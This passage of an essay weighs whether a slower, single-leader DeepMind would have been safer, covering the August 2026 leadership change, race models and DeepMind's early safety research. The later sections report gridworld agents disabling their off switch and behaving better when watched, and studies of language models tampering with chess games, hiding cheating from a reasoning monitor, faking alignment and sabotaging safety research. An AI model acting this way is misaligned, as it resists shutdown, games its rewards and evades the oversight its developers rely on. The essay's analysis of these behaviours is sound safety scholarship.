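Altman and Musk both supported a slowdown, so expressing support for one was weak evidence of anyone's caution. An offer to pause some part of Gemini's development for a stated time, whether or not the others did the same, would have been stronger evidence. Hassabis could no longer order such a pause himself, because he had given up running the laboratory the month before.

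In October Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that recent break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots". He said worse could come within a couple of years and the world would eventually need an international standards body that didn't stifle innovation, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026). He also said laboratories should probably test new models offline first. NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years* describes this suggestion as a response to escapes by other companies' models, though Google had by then confirmed an accident of its own.

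At the same conference Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said companies were competing so hard that they weren't spending enough time on testing. She was talking about all of the companies, and Hassabis has given the same diagnosis.

### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman, but it did not name a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president under Pichai. Hassabis remained head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold.

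Google presented this as good news in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a joint announcement by Pichai and Hassabis (2026). According to Axios, Hassabis wrote that he felt general AI was "close at hand" and that he wanted the "time and space to focus on the big picture". A spokesperson described his new role as an expanded one that would let him concentrate on science and long-term strategy.

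But the engineers who spoke to Nolan thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A third compared Hassabis with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on Gemini, and said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google denied that power was shifting. It said Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

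Nolan's sources were three current engineers and one former employee, all anonymous, from a laboratory of thousands. They were tired, some were upset, and people in London had their own reasons to dislike a move to California. But the new reporting line is public and supports them on the main point. Before August, someone with the title of chief executive ran DeepMind and stood between Pichai and its researchers, but afterwards nobody did.

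The two accounts can both be true. Hassabis may have wanted to get back to science, as Albergotti's sources claim, and Google may have been glad to have Gemini under someone closer to headquarters. Hassabis had also spent the spring and summer saying that the race wasn't the most important thing, even though his job was to win it.

Memos quoted by Axios show that the people now in charge wanted to move quickly. Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work." Kavukcuoglu promised to keep the mission of building AI responsibly, and said the laboratory had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". The parts Axios quotes do not mention going more slowly.

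Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company with several colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on Gopher. Dean said that outside Google they might make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interests. Google invested in the new company, so the parting was friendly, but Dean evidently expected to face less commercial pressure outside Google.

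### "Priority zero"

By late November Google was back near the front. It had released four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Morris (2026) describes the Gemini team's reaction in *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Improving Themselves*, the Arabic version of his Financial Times interview with Kavukcuoglu. He reports that Gemini researchers had put up an August analysis at their desks that declared them finished. He says they asked for it to be withdrawn once they had retaken the top of the rankings.

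In 2021, Kavukcuoglu told Fortune that selling Gopher was "not the focus right now". He has since told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Morris reports that he now describes reaching general AI first as the laboratory's constant goal. He said he still worked very closely with Hassabis but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from frontier language models.

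Kavukcuoglu also attributed the recent gains to models that help build their successors. This kind of progress makes people worry most about losing control of AI, because each improvement can speed up the next. He said Google would keep humans overseeing the process for that reason, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

His account is hard to reconcile with the Argon safety report. In October Google had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said that parts of the work were becoming automated and that people remained involved. Both statements may be true, since automating some tasks could help researchers a good deal without speeding up the whole process much, and the later models may have done more than Argon. Or the safety staff may have been more conservative in their claims than an executive talking to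 a newspaper. Which explanation is right matters because the framework has a separate critical level for speeding up AI research, and Google relies partly on its own account of its progress to decide whether a model has reached it.

Hassabis gave up running the laboratory at 50, which is a problem for any argument that rests on what he wanted. The founders expected general AI in about 2030, and his careful path would have added one or two decades. Somebody would have had to keep to it until 2040 or 2050, when Hassabis, who was born in 1976, would have been about 64 or 74. Even without OpenAI, Google would have chosen his successor, and no known term of the 2014 sale required it to choose someone who shared his patience.

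Hassabis might not have left if there had been less competition. His old job had become largely about shipping Gemini, while his new one is closer to what he did before ChatGPT. Kavukcuoglu's priorities also reflect the race he inherited, and he might have run an unchallenged DeepMind differently. But he joined in 2012, helped to write the Atari paper and stayed throughout the laboratory's science-first decade, so he was as likely as anyone to have absorbed Hassabis's approach. Within four months of taking over, he was describing his aim as getting there first.

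## Would a slower single leader have been safer?

Even if DeepMind had kept its lead and its managers had stayed as patient as Hassabis sounded, the world would have been safer only if the laboratory could have used the extra time to make its systems safer, and if the delay hadn't created new dangers.

### The argument from a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers several projects that are all close to building a machine far cleverer than people. The first to succeed stands to gain so much that each has a reason to skimp on safety. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, he thought cooperation would slow progress and saw this as a benefit because it would give people more time to respond.

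Bostrom put the case more concretely three years later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He imagined a control method that would take six months to design and test, and that nobody could start on until the rest of the system worked. As in Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma, only a team far ahead could do this work without risking its lead.

Safety might also make a system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If everyone's computing power doubled each year, a leader using the safe AI would have to be between six and seven years ahead to match a rival using the unsafe one. He thinks the slower speed might be temporary, because the leader could use the time to find a better method or arrange a worldwide agreement.

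Bostrom thanks DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for their comments on the paper. They therefore knew the argument, though they may not have accepted all of it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned the idea into a small mathematical model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system then works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

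*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is its lead over the second team. The other quantity, *e*, is enmity: 0 means that a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, and 1 means that it thinks this would be as bad as a disaster.

The formula comes from the second team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a result worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that careful without losing. With a lead of 0.25 and full enmity, the leader takes a quarter of the possible precautions. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety.

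The table shows the chance of disaster if capability can vary as much as safety. The inputs are arbitrary, so only the comparisons mean much.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 0.5 | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

The model supports the case for a single leader, because extra teams make this kind of race more dangerous and a longer lead makes it safer. But Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger also rises when teams know more about capabilities. If two hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster in the same example falls from 67 to 50 per cent. A laboratory that wanted a safer race would therefore have had a reason not to reveal its capability publicly, as DeepMind did when its program beat a Go champion on television.

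A leader also has to know that it is ahead. OpenAI set off the commercial race with ChatGPT, and McCluskey writes in his *Book review* of Mallaby's biography that the company hurried it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

With no rivals, a team in this model takes every precaution, because the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. Real precautions also cost money and delay revenue, which matters to an owner like Google. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it takes enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, compares AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who at least had a safety manual. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence,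 a team's good intentions won't help it build one safely.

It is reasonable to expect that a single leader would use its extra time for safety research. But if that research failed, the leader would have to stop until it succeeded, and six months or two years might be far too short.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, thought that safety and capability might not compete much in practice, since customers could reward ethical companies and some systems might need to be safe to be useful. To the extent that he is right, a race does less harm and a lead does less to improve safety.

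So the argument holds only if the lead lasts longer than the safety work takes, the leader recognises when to stop, and its owner lets it stop. Somebody also has to prevent rivals from building the unsafe version when they catch up. Finally, the leader needs useful work to do while it waits, and DeepMind's early research gives some idea of what that work might have been.

### DeepMind's safety research before 2020

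In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper on how to build agents that would neither seek nor avoid interruption. An agent that receives no reward after it is switched off has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Their result depends on how an agent learns, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explains. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates each estimate using the best action available next, whatever the agent actually does. A person's override therefore doesn't lower the agent's estimate of the situation that led to it, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid such situations. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions do affect its estimates, though a simple change can sometimes correct this. The result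 is encouraging, but it covers only interruptions in which people override the agent's action.

The most influential paper came a year later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were trying to train agents for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily score, such as scrambling an egg. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulation, and the program cuts out pairs of clips one or two seconds long.
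2. A person watches each pair and says which clip looks better.
3. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward.
4. The agent uses reinforcement learning to earn more of the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

If the network gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

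exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Equal rewards give an even chance, and an advantage of 1 gives a chance of about 73 per cent. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

People typically needed three to five seconds for each comparison, and they judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. With 15 minutes to five hours of feedback, agents learned most of the Atari and simulated robotics tasks without seeing the real score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback during training, because otherwise the agent could exploit mistakes in the learned reward.

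This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and DeepMind used a version for Sparrow. Three of the paper's six authors listed DeepMind as their employer and two listed OpenAI, so two rival laboratories jointly produced one of the most widely used safety techniques. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's founding immediately ended cooperation on safety. It doesn't prove that the field needed both laboratories, because without OpenAI some of the same people might have done the work inside Google. Dario Amodei, one of the OpenAI authors, had previously worked at Google Brain.

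Later in 2017, Leike and colleagues published a set of tests for eight safety problems. Each test takes place on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees one score and learns to increase it, while a second, hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

In one grid, the agent must cross a square that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. It can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses one point, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. If the direct route takes ten steps and the detour 15, the direct route scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. Pressing the button scores 35 every time, so an agent that maximises the visible score will disable its own off switch. The hidden score excludes interrupted episodes, so the direct route scores higher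 on it, by 40 to 35.

Another grid has a supervisor who is present in half the episodes and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. A good agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The designers compare the problem to diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard agents, one of them a descendant of DQN. Both learned to raise the visible score but did badly on the hidden one in problems where the two scores differed. The researchers expected this, because the agents weren't designed to handle these problems. The tests mainly identified problems that still needed solving.

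*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a way to do some of it. Researchers would learn from people what those people want, then train an agent to achieve it, as in the 2017 experiments. For work too difficult for people to judge unaided, researchers would first train simpler agents to help. For instance, an agent could check the facts in a long report to help a person judge it. The paper was a research plan and left open whether each round of helpers would be reliable enough to train the next.

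DeepMind would probably have written more papers like these with more time. It had started before commercial pressure required it to, and its co-founder Legg co-authored several of them. But most of this work concerned simple agents in games and grids. The gridworlds' designers left out some problems that they found harder to express on a grid. These included understanding what happens inside a network and supervising work that people can't easily judge, both of which later became central.

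Bostrom's six-month example suggests that a year of delay is more useful once an advanced system is in the laboratory than before it is built, if some safety work has to wait for that system. Hassabis's ideal plan was to take extra care in the last stages, but DeepMind's late start on language models would have put much of the delay at the beginning, when its safety researchers had only toy systems to study.

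### One company in charge

A lead that lets a company be careful also gives it power over everyone else. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI and decide its values. The next year she was at DeepMind, where she co-wrote the gridworlds paper.

Bostrom agrees that closer competition makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, and he quotes Musk giving this as a reason for OpenAI. He separates this from the question of a "singleton", his term for a world with one coordinated authority at the top. Many people could share control of such a world. A laboratory far ahead of its competitors isn't a singleton, though it might be able to create one on its own terms.

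A company answerable to shareholders would have owned DeepMind's technology, and outsiders had no reliable way to restrain it. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis's remaining safeguard was a "seat at the table" at Google. Mallaby called this a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". He also said that DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he couldn't publish what he had learned about Project Mario. If DeepMind was reluctant to disclose even its attempts to make AI safer, it would probably have been at least as reluctant to disclose its failures.

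Hassabis doesn't defend this kind of concentration. At Stanford, he said it was "obviously not correct" for a few people, companies or nations to get the benefits. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said international rules would have to involve governments, academics and civil society as well as companies.

Defenders of a single leader can answer that governments would find one laboratory easier to regulate than six. Bostrom similarly expects coordination to be easier when fewer groups have advanced AI. He also thinks a government that can see what a laboratory has built is better able to take control of it. But that depends on the laboratory being open about its progress, and a more cautious DeepMind might also have been more secretive.

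They can also point out that competition gives little protection against a system that escapes human control. Bostrom doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published methods could all have the same flaw. He adds that competition among early humans did not protect the other human-like species they lived alongside.

People who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have more reason to want a single leader than people who mainly fear how its owner would use it. But DeepMind's lead would have made its systems safer only if all the conditions of Bostrom's argument held, whereas it would have given DeepMind more power in any case.

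### Warning and practice

Slower release would have left governments and the public with less experience with AI. Hassabis counts this experience as a benefit of the race.

Politicians' behaviour supports his view. Mallaby told Goldsmith that in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis privately suggested to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that countries including China discuss AI safety. Britain held a summit of this kind that November. The dozens of governments that attended probably wouldn't have come if the strongest models had still been research projects that their voters had never heard of.

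Mallaby gave a second example from 2026. The Trump administration had wanted little to do with regulating AI, but it changed course within weeks when Anthropic's model Mythos appeared to threaten banks and the internet. Officials responded to an actual system in a way they hadn't responded to predictions.

Bostrom thinks that builders can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. If so, outside researchers can help safety research more than capability research. A slow DeepMind that kept its models in the laboratory, where outsiders could not study them, would have lost some of that help.

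One reply is that practice with weak systems may not prepare anyone for strong ones. Chatbots have taught people that AI makes things up, which is useful to know, but not how to control a system cleverer than they are. Releasing chatbots also brought in the customers and money that made competition so fierce.

A better reply is that a laboratory can warn people without selling them anything. It could demonstrate its systems to governments, publish the results of dangerous-capability tests and let outside researchers examine its models. Bostrom similarly recommends being open about safety methods, goals and plans but more cautious about sharing code and algorithms as advanced AI approaches. DeepMind did nearly the opposite in 2022, when it published guidance on how to train better language models but kept its own models private.

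A slower timetable would also have delayed the benefits. Bostrom notes that almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. That is more than half a billion people over a decade, some of whom advanced AI might have saved. Hassabis answers that specialised systems like AlphaFold could have produced many of the medical benefits in the meantime. This is plausible for drug discovery, where his own company is trying it, but less so for discoveries that need more general reasoning. How much the delay matters also depends on how someone weighs people alive now against future generations, who have the most to lose from a catastrophe.

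### The jump from unused computing power

Chips would have kept improving while DeepMind worked on other things, because makers of phones, video games and data centres all want faster ones. If a laboratory starts building large models ten years later, it can make the first ones much larger. Researchers call the computing power left unused in the meantime a hardware overhang. The public would then have missed comparatively harmless intermediate models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and safety researchers would have had less time to learn from them.

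If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it will grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020. At that rate, the same run would cost roughly $300,000 in 2030 and $20,000 in 2040, when a university department could pay for it.

Computing power would probably have grown more slowly without the race. Much of the recent spending on AI chips and data centres happened because companies were competing to build large models, so a world without ChatGPT would have had less computing power to leave unused. Even if chips were cheap, a careful leader could have built larger models in small steps, testing each before moving on, rather than going straight to the biggest one it could afford.

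The greater danger would have come from outsiders. The longer the leader waited, the less a newcomer would have had to spend to catch up after discovering that large language models work. Bostrom considers a related case in which the hardware is ready and one last algorithm sets off very rapid progress. He thinks that if research is open, even a small group has a better chance of supplying that algorithm and taking control of the future. So a long delay might have made DeepMind's lead less secure during the years when it was supposed to be using it.

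### Agents trained on reward

A DeepMind-led field might also have built a different kind of general AI. Hassabis said at Stanford that the effectiveness of transformers for language was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the world, through robots or in simulations. If DeepMind's original expectation had guided the field, general AI might have come from reward-trained agents like AlphaZero and MuZero.

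The same belief about method explains much of DeepMind's delay with language models. The longer that belief had delayed the field, the more likely the resulting AI would have been an agent trained on reward. So whether the slower world would have been safer depends partly on how hard such agents are to control.

Some researchers expect agents trained from scratch to be harder to align with what people want. Such an agent learns only from its reward, and designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into a formula. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. Unless somebody includes the vase in the reward, the robot has no reason to avoid it. Such an agent also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. And people would struggle to read its plans if it made them as lists of numbers, as MuZero does.

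A model trained on human text starts with a lot of information about what people want. That text includes descriptions of broken vases and people's annoyance at them. The model can also take instructions in ordinary language and write out its reasoning, which its developers can inspect.

Other researchers think the difference is smaller. A model can learn what people want without having that as its goal, and one trained on millions of books has also learned a lot about lying and manipulation. AlphaZero has learned nothing about people and couldn't deceive anyone. Its goal is also explicit, which makes at least some of its failures easier to define and test for. Christiano and colleagues had shown that an agent can learn its reward from people's judgements, so a DeepMind-led field would not have had to write every goal by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both kinds of system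 because they think nobody can reliably choose a superintelligence's goals.

The two methods have converged in practice, because language models are now also trained heavily on reward. According to Versolexis, Hassabis told Abram that foundation models like Gemini still need the kind of search and planning that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo. He said that making sure increasingly autonomous agents can't get around their instructions is an "incredibly hard technical challenge." He values human feedback for more than safety, and in McDowell's transcript he suggests that people pass on some of their own experience of the real world when they approve or reject a model's answers.

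Recent findings suggest that training with reward brings back the old problems even when a model starts from human text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, without human-written examples of reasoning. The model got much better at mathematics, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. The next month, a team led by Alexander Bondarenko reported an experiment in which language models had to beat a strong chess program. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing properly. Older models with less reinforcement learning did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

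Researchers at OpenAI found in March 2025 that they could catch a model cheating on programming tasks by having another model read its reasoning. When they penalised the model too heavily for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This resembles the absent supervisor in DeepMind's grid, because the model behaved well only where it was monitored.

Anthropic's researchers reported a more worrying result that November. After they let a model learn to cheat on some of the company's real coding exercises, it also behaved badly in other ways, such as pretending to share its trainers' aims and trying to sabotage safety research. But when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated but mostly didn't pick up the other bad behaviour.

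The gridworlds DeepMind used to test simple agents in 2017 are still useful for studying language models, a kind of system it wasn't expecting. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, used the gridworlds to study how language models exploit their rewards.

Most of these experiments were artificial, and they used models that companies had already built, so they don't establish how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. But they suggest that more reward training makes a model harder to trust. They also show an advantage of starting from text, because OpenAI's researchers could detect cheating by reading the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's could reduce the harm by explaining something to the model in words. Neither technique would work on a system like AlphaZero. If DeepMind had reached general AI mainly through reward-trained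 agents, it might have needed many of its extra years to find substitutes for these techniques.
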